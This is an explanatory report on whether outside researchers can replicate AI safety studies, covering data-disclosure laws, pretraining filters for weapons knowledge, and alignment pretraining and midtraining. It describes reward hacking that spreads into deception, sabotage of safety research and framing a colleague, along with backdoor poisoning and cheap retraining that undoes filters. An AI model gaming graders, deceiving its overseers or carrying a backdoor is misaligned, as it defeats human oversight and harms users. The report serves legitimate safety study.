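
### Could a researcher repeat a study from a summary?

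Shen and colleagues identify three gaps in laws on data transparency. The "specification gap" is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and the information it requires. The "enforcement gap" arises when nobody makes companies comply or checks what they publish. The "impact gap" arises when accurate information changes nothing.

They match each aim, such as protecting privacy or copyright, with the least disclosure that would achieve it. They don't consider the aim of repeating a safety study, but the same method works for it. One example is the team that wants to repeat a company's study of a weapons filter on similar data.

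| What the team needs | AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | General description | Large public datasets and top web domains |
| Amount of data | A range is enough | One of three ranges |
| Data mixture | Not required | Not required |
| Definition of hazardous text | Only the purpose of cleaning | Only measures against illegal content |
| Filter's threshold and error rate | Not required | Not required |
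| Amount of text removed | Not required | Not required |

Neither law gives a researcher enough to repeat the study, even when a developer fully complies. The team could use a good European summary to choose similar sources, but it would have to guess the rest, so a failed replication would be hard to interpret.

Shen and colleagues use the history of American food labels to show how enforcement can go wrong. When the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008, the agency obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Food inspectors can at least test the product in a laboratory, whereas someone with only a finished model can't verify most of what its developer says about the training data.

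California has not put any agency in charge of checking summaries under AB 2013. Popular AI reports that the state's justice department has requested money to monitor and enforce the law. That might help, but Shen and colleagues doubt that the state government has enough AI expertise. The EU is better placed because it has a standard form, large fines and a responsible office, the AI Office. But the AI Office would still need to inspect data or internal records to find out whether a summary was true.

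Food labels also illustrate the impact gap. After the United States required companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because a company was less likely to face a penalty for declaring sesame than for leaving it out. Google's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted and personal material similarly protects the company whatever the data contains, but someone choosing between AI products learns almost nothing from it.

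Shen and colleagues recommend that a disclosure law have one clear aim, a standard format and an audience able to interpret the results, such as academics or journalists. For safety research, the law might require developers to report how they defined hazardous text, how much they removed and how often their filter failed. Developers would find it hard to argue that these figures were valuable property. The state could also defend the law on grounds of public safety, a stronger justification than helping consumers compare chatbots.

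## Can outsiders check whether filtering makes a model safer?

The disclosure laws in California and the EU do not require a developer to report whether its weapons filter works, so outsiders depend on what companies and researchers choose to publish. Measuring a filter's effect takes two models that differ only in their data, one trained on the filtered corpus and one on the unfiltered corpus. Both then take the same test. If A₀ is the unfiltered model's accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects and A₁ is the filtered model's, the effect of the filter is

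A₀ − A₁.

Anyone who can use the filtered model can measure A₁. Usually only the developer can supply A₀, the same measurement on an otherwise identical model trained without filtering, because companies rarely release that version and often have no reason to train it.

### Anthropic's experiment

In an experiment published on its research blog in August 2025, Anthropic removed information about CBRN weapons from pretraining data to see whether this would keep a model from learning it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that methods for making a finished model forget such information often leave some of it behind or damage other abilities.

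One study compared six ways of recognising hazardous documents. The cheapest measured how often a document used names from a list of sensitive terms. The most expensive gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written definition of prohibited content and asked it to flag violations. Another used a much smaller language model trained on examples of harmful and harmless text.

To compare these classifiers, Chen and colleagues needed documents that someone had already labelled, and they had none. They generated some by having Claude answer ordinary science questions and questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. They scored each classifier by

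F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of flagged documents that really are harmful and R is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1. Claude with the written definition scored 0.96 and the small trained model 0.94.

Running Claude over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small model and tried adding Claude as a second check. The combination failed, and a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the test documents Claude wrote. A company could therefore truthfully publish an F1 score of 0.96 for a classifier that was useless as a filter.

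F1 scores also depend on how common harmful documents are. Suppose a classifier catches 94% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 6% of harmless ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, its F1 score is 0.94. From a million web pages, 1,000 of them harmful, it would remove 940 harmful pages and about 60,000 harmless ones. The developer could make the classifier less strict, but it would then miss more of the harmful pages.

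The filter worked with the small classifier alone. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models learned from the same number of examples. At the filter setting they highlight, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They found no significant drop in general knowledge, ordinary biology and chemistry, prose, code or mathematics, although the mathematics results varied a lot between settings.

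### What the 33% figure means

Chen and colleagues describe this result as a 33% reduction. Each WMDP question has four options, so a model that knew nothing would get about 25% right by guessing. They compare how far each model scored above that level:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

The filtered model lost about a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, which amounts to only about three more wrong answers per hundred questions. Both descriptions are accurate, but they give very different impressions of the filter's effect.

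Both accuracies carry a margin of ±0.4 points. If the two errors are independent, the relative error of the ratio is

√[(0.4/5.8)² + (0.4/8.7)²] ≈ 0.083,

which puts the reduction at 33%, give or take about 5.5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues do not say what the ±0.4 represents. If it is a standard error, the 95% range for the reduction runs from about 22% to 44%. If it is already a 95% margin, the range is about 28% to 39%. The fall is too large in either case to be the kind of noise that the margin measures.

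It is less clear which kind of noise the 0.4-point margin measures. A model's score depends partly on which questions the test happens to include. For that source of error alone to be as small as 0.4 points, the test would need about 14,000 questions, several times as many as WMDP contains. The margin may instead describe how much the score varied when Chen and colleagues repeated the test. Two models trained on identical data can also score differently because training involves randomness, and they do not report how many pairs they trained at this size. They also do not say whether they chose the filter setting before or after seeing the results. If they chose it afterwards, the 33% probably makes filtering look somewhat more effective than it is.

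### What Anthropic left out

An outside team that wanted to repeat the experiment would be missing:

- the number of parameters in the "medium" model that produced the main result
- the size, sources and proportions of the corpus
- the share of documents that the filter removed
- the labelled examples that trained the classifier
- the list of sensitive names
- the two models

Chen and colleagues publish the classifier's threshold, 0.939, but nobody can apply it without the classifier. They also refer readers to another Anthropic paper for an example of a written definition of harmful content.

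Anthropic has an obvious security reason to withhold the list of names, but it is harder to see how a weapons builder could use the model's size or the share of data removed. Those two figures would help researchers a great deal. A filter that removes 0.1% of a corpus loses so little text that any developer could adopt it, while one that removes 10% might discard a lot of useful text.

Chen and colleagues also did not measure how much of the hazardous knowledge would return if someone with a copy of a filtered model trained it further on the removed material. They left this important test to future work.

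### A public experiment

The same month, EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a similar experiment that others could repeat. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens from the public DCLM corpus and then 50 billion tokens with a higher share of specialised and instructional text. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, each model took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, which would cost around $60,000 at Olmo 3's price per operation.

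Their filter had two stages. First, software searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats. The list had about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the study on the group's blog. Almost 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of the terms to need further checks. A small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents then judged the rest. The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training a model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips.

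O'Brien and colleagues tried two versions of the filter. The strong filter skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in the final stage. The weak filter treated the pretraining data the same way but kept final-stage documents that the classifier cleared, so it discarded only 5.0% of the documents in that stage. The researchers replaced the discarded documents with ones that the blocklist had caught and the classifier had cleared, so that the training data still included plenty of ordinary science.

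O'Brien and colleagues also looked for flaws in the test. On the biology part of WMDP, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, well above either of Anthropic's models, although Anthropic may have used a different selection of WMDP questions. The unfiltered Anthropic model was evidently weak at this kind of test, so its results are limited evidence about the most capable models. O'Brien and colleagues removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second version, with 1,076 questions, they scored each answer separately so that a model could not compare the options.

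On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, reduced scores further. The weak filter caused no noticeable loss of general knowledge, but EleutherAI reports that the strong filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU.

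### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so O'Brien and colleagues tested whether doing so would undo the filter's effect. They trained the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the papers used to build the blocklist. The filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's. Circuit breaking failed much sooner. Training on harmless Wikipedia text was enough to undo it, but did not change the filtered models' scores.

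The paper reports how long this retraining took and on what hardware, so another team could estimate its price. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put a single run at about $50. They treat this as roughly the cost of reversing the safeguard, which is a slight overstatement because the filtered models had not fully caught up when the run ended. Still, the estimate shows that the price of computing power would stop few people.

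O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that the bigger obstacle is finding suitable text, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. How much protection this gives depends on how much of the relevant text is already easy to collect, which they did not study.

The filter failed when the prompt contained the missing knowledge. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions with Claude's help, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and gave the models the abstract with the question. The filtered models then did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to the filter prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and a prompt that supplied the missing knowledge.

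O'Brien and colleagues released the filtered and unfiltered models, the training data and the code, so anyone can measure A₀ and A₁ without training a model. As a precaution, they withheld the documents that the filter removed. An auditor can still identify those documents by running the published filter on the original public corpus, then check whether any were removed by mistake.

The study had other limits despite its openness. The models were weaker than other open models of their size and had not been trained as chatbots. The tests measured factual knowledge, not whether a model could help someone carry out a plan. It is also uncertain how well results from small public models predict the behaviour of large private ones.

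### Anthropic loses interest in filtering

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided filtering was not the right way to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. He acknowledged that if a model had never learned the relevant information, neither a user who got around its refusals nor a thief who stole its parameters could extract it.

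But Wei wrote that removing only text directly about such weapons had "relatively small effects". Broader filtering had given mixed results. He thought going further would probably remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models did more of their own research online. Anthropic preferred to screen users' conversations with classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a new way around them.

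Wei gave no figures. Kyle O'Brien, one of the two lead authors of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but thought that people should see more evidence before changing their minds about filtering. Speaking for himself, he listed what he would need to know:

- how much the filter reduced dangerous knowledge compared with related, useful knowledge
- whether Anthropic used a simple blocklist or a filter with several stages
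- whether it replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on similar subjects
- whether it tried to restore lost useful knowledge with extra training on safe data
- whether it used textbook questions or practical tasks designed by experts
- whether it had run these experiments or was extrapolating from simpler ones

Some of these details could change the conclusion. O'Brien's team had found that replacing the removed documents with general biology text prevented most of the damage to a model's ordinary biology knowledge. If Anthropic did not do this, it may have overestimated how much scientific knowledge a model has to lose when its training data is filtered.

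Wei could have been describing the same result as the optimistic blog post of August 2025, even though his account seems to contradict it. The fall of 2.9 points is small, but it is also a loss of one-third of the advantage over guessing, which is substantial. Alternatively, Anthropic could have run later experiments on larger models and got worse results. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, but Anthropic could settle this by publishing a few numbers that would reveal nothing about weapons.

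### Disagreements that data would not settle

Publishing those numbers would resolve only part of the dispute.

| Point in dispute | Would disclosure settle it? |
|---|---|
| How much narrow filtering reduced dangerous knowledge | Yes, if Anthropic published scores for filtered and unfiltered models |
| How much useful science broad filtering removed | Largely, if it published scores at several filter settings |
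| Whether filtering still helps when a model can search the web | Partly, because the answer also depends on who the likely attackers are |
| Whether a company that monitors conversations also needs a filter | Partly, because it also depends on how far one trusts the monitoring |
| How much lost science is an acceptable price | No, because this is a question of values |

Wei was writing about Claude, which people can use only through services that Anthropic or its partners control. O'Brien's team had studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, where no company can screen the conversation. O'Brien accepted that people could reasonably disagree about filtering closed models, because those models have other safeguards. Filtering might not be worth the effort for Claude even if it is among the best protections available for an open-weight model.

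The two sides also largely agree about search tools. O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant abstracts in the prompt to imitate a model with a perfect search engine, and the filter stopped working. Anyone who expects models to search freely can conclude that a company will have to monitor conversations anyway, which makes the filter look redundant. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find a document with a search tool could read it without the model. That is true of a single clear document, but it is less reassuring when a capable model can combine many sources and explain them to a beginner.

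For closed models, they even see an advantage in this weakness. A company could give trusted scientists access to a separate database of sensitive material, while everyone else gets only the filtered model. O'Brien later suggested that a company could instead train a second model on the removed data and offer it only to registered users such as biologists. Either arrangement would reduce the harm to science that worried Wei, although the company would have to decide whom to trust.

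### Can a filter be more precise?

Wei's narrow filters did too little, and the broad ones removed too much. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to ease this trade-off by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. If an article about farming contains two sentences about an infectious disease, a document filter has to keep or discard the entire article, but a token filter can remove just those sentences.

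Rathi is affiliated with Anthropic, but he and Radford used FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus of educational web pages. They could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

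They measured the result as a slowdown,

S = C / C₀,

where C is the computation used to train the filtered model and C₀ is the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, S was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with the most thorough form of token filtering. In other words, the model trained on token-filtered data was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than one 7,000th of the computation. The slowdown grew with the size of the model.

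The figure of 7,000 makes token filtering look more decisive than it was in other tests. Rathi and Radford point out that prediction error on medical text is very close to what the filter directly changes. Both kinds of filtering lowered scores on two sets of medical exam questions to near chance. Token filtering also slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject nearest to medicine, but had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities.

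The researchers then deliberately added mistakes to the filter's labels. When the error rate was already low, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier if the model was large enough, although it somewhat weakened everything else the model learned. This experiment gives outside researchers a good reason to ask companies for their filters' error rates.

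Token filtering also affected how easily the models learned to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained them to decline medical questions and answer others. Models trained with the thorough form of token filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more of the other questions. The model trained with document filtering refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

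Outsiders can check these results more easily than those of Anthropic's weapons experiment, because the corpus is public and the paper lists a code repository. But the results don't show how well the same method would work on weapons knowledge. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages a filter misses.

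### Protein models

Some of the same questions arise for protein language models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins much as chatbots learn patterns in text. Biologists use them to study and design proteins, and developers typically release their weights publicly. Maiwald and colleagues removed different groups of viral proteins from a public database, then trained models on the remaining data at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

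Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect was greater in larger models. On a test of how mutations affect proteins, the filtered models improved with size only 36% as much as the unfiltered models did on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

Retraining the filtered models on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80, even at the largest size. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. Still, Maiwald and colleagues do not regard filtering alone as a robust safeguard, and they think developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

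They also compared narrow and broad filters. In models with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but its effect on viral proteins was only about 1.6 times as large. This looks more encouraging for narrow filtering than Wei's experience with text. But protein databases record which organism each protein came from, so a precise filter is much easier to build for them than for web pages.

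Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, the filtered and removed data, and the retraining code because the results could help someone undo a safeguard. However, they named the public database and described their filtering rules, training settings and tests in detail, so another team could rebuild the experiment if it could pay for the computation. Rebuilding it would be worthwhile because Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

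Maiwald and colleagues' findings conflict with Rathi and Radford's on one point. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more retraining, as a share of their original training data, to recover what the filter had removed, while Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less. The difference could come from the type of model, the type of data or how each team measured recovery. Researchers can investigate this because both teams described their methods, but they have no comparable way to investigate why Anthropic's view of filtering changed.

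### Filters in released models

OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. In the model card, quoted by Goldman, OpenAI wrote that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing GPT-4o's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) filters. Researchers can download the models, test what they learned about biology and try to retrain them. But OpenAI did not release versions trained without the filter, so nobody outside the company can measure the unfiltered baseline, A₀.

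OpenAI is not unusual in this. EleutherAI found that none of the developers that reported filtering for safety had disclosed their methods, how much data they removed or a precise measure of the effect. Stella Biderman, the group's director, told Goldman she was tired of hearing that training datasets are too large for anyone to know what is in them. Her team's filter weakens that excuse, because it processed more than 400 million documents in under two days. Leading companies have larger datasets, but they also have far more chips to process them.

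The Chinese company Moonshot published more about its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Moonshot reported that, on its own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version, trained without it, solved 81%.

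The removal therefore doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%. Without the removal, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points, and the removal reduced that gain by about a sixth. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By Moonshot's own count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, which is higher than the released version's score but lower than the full version's.

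Moonshot planned to publish the model's parameters by 4 November, which would let outsiders test the released version. But they could not confirm the 90.5% figure without both the other version and Moonshot's own test.

It is also doubtful that Moonshot filtered the pretraining data. Maier (2026) concludes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If he is right, Moonshot may have removed the material only from the later stages, and the base model could already have learned from similar text. The new model might then score lower because it had less practice at hacking, not because it lacks the knowledge, and a user might be able to restore the skill with little retraining. Researchers who have the parameters can test that without Moonshot's help.

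## Which other safety findings rest on data that outsiders cannot see?

Developers filter out texts about weapons to limit what a model knows, but training data can also affect how it tends to behave. Researchers call a model misaligned when it acts against the intentions of its developers or users, for example by lying to them or sabotaging their work. Some of the main experiments on how data causes misalignment used public datasets, so other teams could repeat them closely. Another used a company's private training tasks, and outsiders who built substitute tasks got mixed results.

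### Stories about AI in the pretraining data

The web contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive or overpower people, from science fiction to safety research. A model trained on this text might learn to expect bad behaviour from an AI assistant, then behave badly when it plays that role. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens from the public DCLM corpus, then on 50 billion tokens that included higher-quality text.

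The researchers trained one model on the ordinary data and another on the same data with most text about AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary data plus invented news stories, research papers and film plots, which made up about 1% of the training text. The invented texts for one of these models described AIs that gave in to a temptation to misbehave, and those for the other described AIs that resisted it.

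Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 short scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Tice and colleagues had based the invented documents on 2,671 of the scenarios and held back the other 1,503.

| Training data | Bad choices in scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices in held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
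| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Stories of well-behaved AIs helped in both groups of scenarios. Stories of misbehaving AIs had an effect only in scenarios they resembled, which is weak evidence that such stories make a model worse in general. But removing text about AI reduced bad choices in both groups, so typical web writing about AI may do some harm. A model that chose at random would pick the bad action half the time, so some of the 45% may come from confusion.

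All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to behave well, the model trained on ordinary data chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Oddly, the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs now did better than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily if the model's earlier training included many examples of it.

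Each training run took about 20,000 chip-hours, or $40,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The team could not afford to repeat the runs with different random starting points, but it released the models, documents and scenarios.

### OpenAI repeats the experiment

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes using the released documents to train a much more capable model, a private one about the size of the company's reasoning model o4-mini. OpenAI trained three versions. Between pretraining and post-training, a stage called midtraining, one version trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another trained on the same number about misbehaving AIs, and the third skipped the stage. OpenAI then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code. It left out safety training, which might have hidden the effect of the documents.

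On the original scenarios, the three versions ranked in the order that Tice and colleagues would predict, but the differences were smaller. In tests of ordinary conversation, the versions trained on the two kinds of document usually behaved similarly, and as well as or better than the version trained on neither. On one of these tests, the version trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. On agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task by taking a series of actions, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

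OpenAI confirmed the effect on questions close to the training documents but found little sign that it would make a working AI agent safer. This may be because OpenAI added the documents only after pretraining, or because its training in reasoning was much heavier. Its corpus presumably also contains many stories about AI. The corpus and reasoning tasks are private, so outsiders cannot investigate these explanations on the same model or repeat OpenAI's study, though OpenAI could repeat the public one.

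### Does it matter when a model reads the text?

Tice and colleagues found that developers could add documents about well-behaved AIs late in training. After post-training, their model made bad choices 13.2% of the time if it had been trained on these documents throughout the earlier training, and 15.2% of the time if it had been trained on them only in the last 1% of that earlier training.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reached a different conclusion with models of up to 3 billion parameters. They used 500 billion tokens from Dolma 3, the public data behind Olmo 3. In about 10% of the documents, they inserted a short first-person comment that judged the text against a written set of values. In moral dilemmas, the model trained on these comments from the start chose the risky action about 18 percentage points less often than a model trained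 without them. A model given the same comments only near the end of pretraining showed no such improvement, but it got better at resisting users who tried to trick it into giving harmful answers.

These studies used different texts and tests, so they do not directly contradict each other. Minder and colleagues also found that the benefit in moral dilemmas depended on post-training with examples in the same style. Starting early rather than late added about 4 points in their smaller model, which had less training, and 19 in the larger one, so a smaller experiment might have missed most of the effect. Both teams released their data, so other researchers could train a model on one study's stories using the other's schedule and see which difference matters.

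Companies are interested in midtraining because it is cheaper than training a new model from scratch. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the rules the models should follow, and found that this substantially reduced misaligned behaviour in agentic tasks. The project came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and the team released the code.

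Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found such effects easy to undo, even in a model with about 110 billion parameters. They invented a job in which an AI sends ships on trading runs and can either follow a charter or maximise profit. They trained the model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples where both aims led to the same choice. The model then followed the charter in 90% of cases where the two aims conflicted. When they replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%, though the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before when asked about it.

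Baines and colleagues expect that their methods differ from current practice at leading companies, and they say more open research would help resolve the question. A company may have found a way to make the effects of midtraining last, or it may rely on a method with the same weakness, and readers probably could not tell which from its published account of a model.

### Cheating in Anthropic's training tasks

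A model can learn to fool the automatic graders that developers use in post-training, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might write a program that quits before the grader's checks run, which a badly designed grader counts as a pass.

In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks that the company uses to train its own products. The models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated situations, cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety research. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which summarises the study, standard safety training made the model behave well in chat-like conversations, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

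The researchers also found a simple remedy, called inoculation prompting, in which they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated, but the bad behaviour no longer spread, perhaps because the training did not teach the model that it was breaking the rules.

Any company that trains models on coding tasks would want to know whether the same thing could happen to its own models. But outsiders don't have Claude's parameters, Anthropic's tasks or the details of Claude's post-training. Golechha, Black and Bloom called this "a blocker for us on follow-up work" in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, so even a government body with its own technical staff lacked what it needed. They released an open version of the experiment in March 2026.

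### Three open versions, three results

Golechha and colleagues used two sizes of the fully open Olmo 3 and two sizes of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. They set programming problems whose graders a model could fool in three ways. Some models got hints about these tricks in their instructions, and others learned about them from about 70,000 invented documents. With hints, all four models learned to cheat under most training settings.

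Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In one test, an AI trading assistant can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. One of the worst-affected Olmo models did this in 65% of trials, but it misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials in three other tests.

The team reports an overall misalignment rate of 12.8% for this model. That figure matches the sum of the four results divided by six, as if two dropped tests counted as zero. Dividing by four gives 19.3%. Golechha and colleagues also replaced Anthropic's grading instructions, because these treated confused or garbled answers from weaker models as misaligned. The change was sensible, but it makes their rates hard to compare with Anthropic's.

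Jose and Stastny got a result much closer to the original in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). They gave Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so it could pass only by cheating. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it became clearly more misaligned than in runs where it did not. Inoculation prompting brought misalignment back to about the level of the models that never cheated, whereas Golechha and colleagues had found no clear benefit from it.

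Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the problem by first training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as useful to developers. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged, but after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. Like the results of Baines and colleagues, this suggests that a model's stated opinions are a poor guide to the effect of its training data.

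In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained the larger GPT-OSS model and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on tasks that allowed many kinds of cheating, without hints or documents, and found almost no wider misbehaviour. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. Yet both models scored about zero on Anthropic's misalignment tests, except that Kimi occasionally failed one, as it had before training. Telling the models during training that cheating was evil did not change this.

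| Model | Training tasks | Did cheating lead to wider misbehaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | Private production tasks | Yes, across many tests |
| Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Public problems with three possible tricks | Sometimes, mostly in two tests |
| Llama 3.3 | Public problems with wrong tests | Yes |
| GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5 | Varied tasks, with code available on request | Almost never |

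The disagreement goes beyond insiders versus outsiders. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained the company's own GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking. The model gave no misaligned answers on their main measure. But activity increased in a part of its internal processing linked to toxic characters, which they thought might be an early warning.

### What could explain the difference

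Golechha and colleagues suggest that Claude may connect cheating with immorality more strongly than open models do. If a model links the two, cheating might lead it to classify itself as immoral. Text about AI in Claude's pretraining data could then be part of the explanation. Researchers could add similar text to Olmo's corpus and repeat the experiment, but they would have to guess how much such text Claude was trained on.

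Yudelson and Ivanov think that hints and invented documents may have mattered in the earlier studies, because such material teaches a model to see "reward hacking" as a single trait that bad characters have. A model that discovers many separate tricks may learn only those tricks. The training in their own study may also have been too weak.

Anthropic could help determine whether the model or the tasks caused the misalignment by training Claude on the public tasks and Olmo on its private ones. If Claude became misaligned on tasks that had little effect on Olmo, the cause would probably be the model or its earlier training. If Olmo became misaligned on Anthropic's tasks, the tasks would be the likelier cause. Anthropic could publish both results without releasing Claude or any of its private tasks.

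Anthropic has already been more open about one model. In 2025 it asked teams of researchers to investigate a model it had secretly trained to exploit flaws in an automatic scoring system and to hide this behavior. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later released an open version of the model and the datasets on Anthropic's research blog. Outsiders are also building substitutes for private tasks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit.

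### Misalignment from a small public dataset

Secrecy delayed research on a related finding much less. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models on examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and did not mention them. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, and some said that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow fault produces much broader ones.

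Nobody outside OpenAI knows everything GPT-4o was trained on, and it is one of the models in which the effect was strongest. But the dataset of faulty code is public and small, so other teams could train any model they had on it. Yudelson and Ivanov produced the effect in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS. Golechha and colleagues saw a smaller effect in the larger Olmo model, whose overall misalignment rate rose by about four percentage points. Jose and Stastny list further studies that found the effect in other model families and with other kinds of training data.

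These teams used other models, so their results show that the effect does not depend on one company's training data. Secrecy may still make it harder to explain why some models are more susceptible than others, since their training data could be part of the reason.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

An attacker can put text on the web in the hope that a developer will train a model on it. If the plan works, the model acquires a backdoor, meaning it behaves normally until someone uses a particular trigger phrase. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

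Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. The researchers, from the AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with about 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

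In these experiments the trigger only made the model produce gibberish, which is easy to measure and fairly harmless. The team then tested another backdoor on Pythia, an older family of fully open models. They resumed training from a saved checkpoint and taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents, and more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The number of poisoned documents was also the main factor when the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests after a trigger.

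Another team could therefore study poisoning without any company's training data, and Pythia's saved checkpoints make this much cheaper. Secrecy is a far greater obstacle to finding out whether a particular commercial model has a backdoor. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so a backdoored model would probably pass them.

Even partial access to the corpus would be of little use. Suppose 250 poisoned documents were hidden among the 3.87 billion in Olmo 3's final mixture. If an auditor read n random documents from a corpus of N documents, k of them poisoned, the chance of finding at least one would be about

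nk / N = (10,000 × 250) / 3.87 billion ≈ 0.00065

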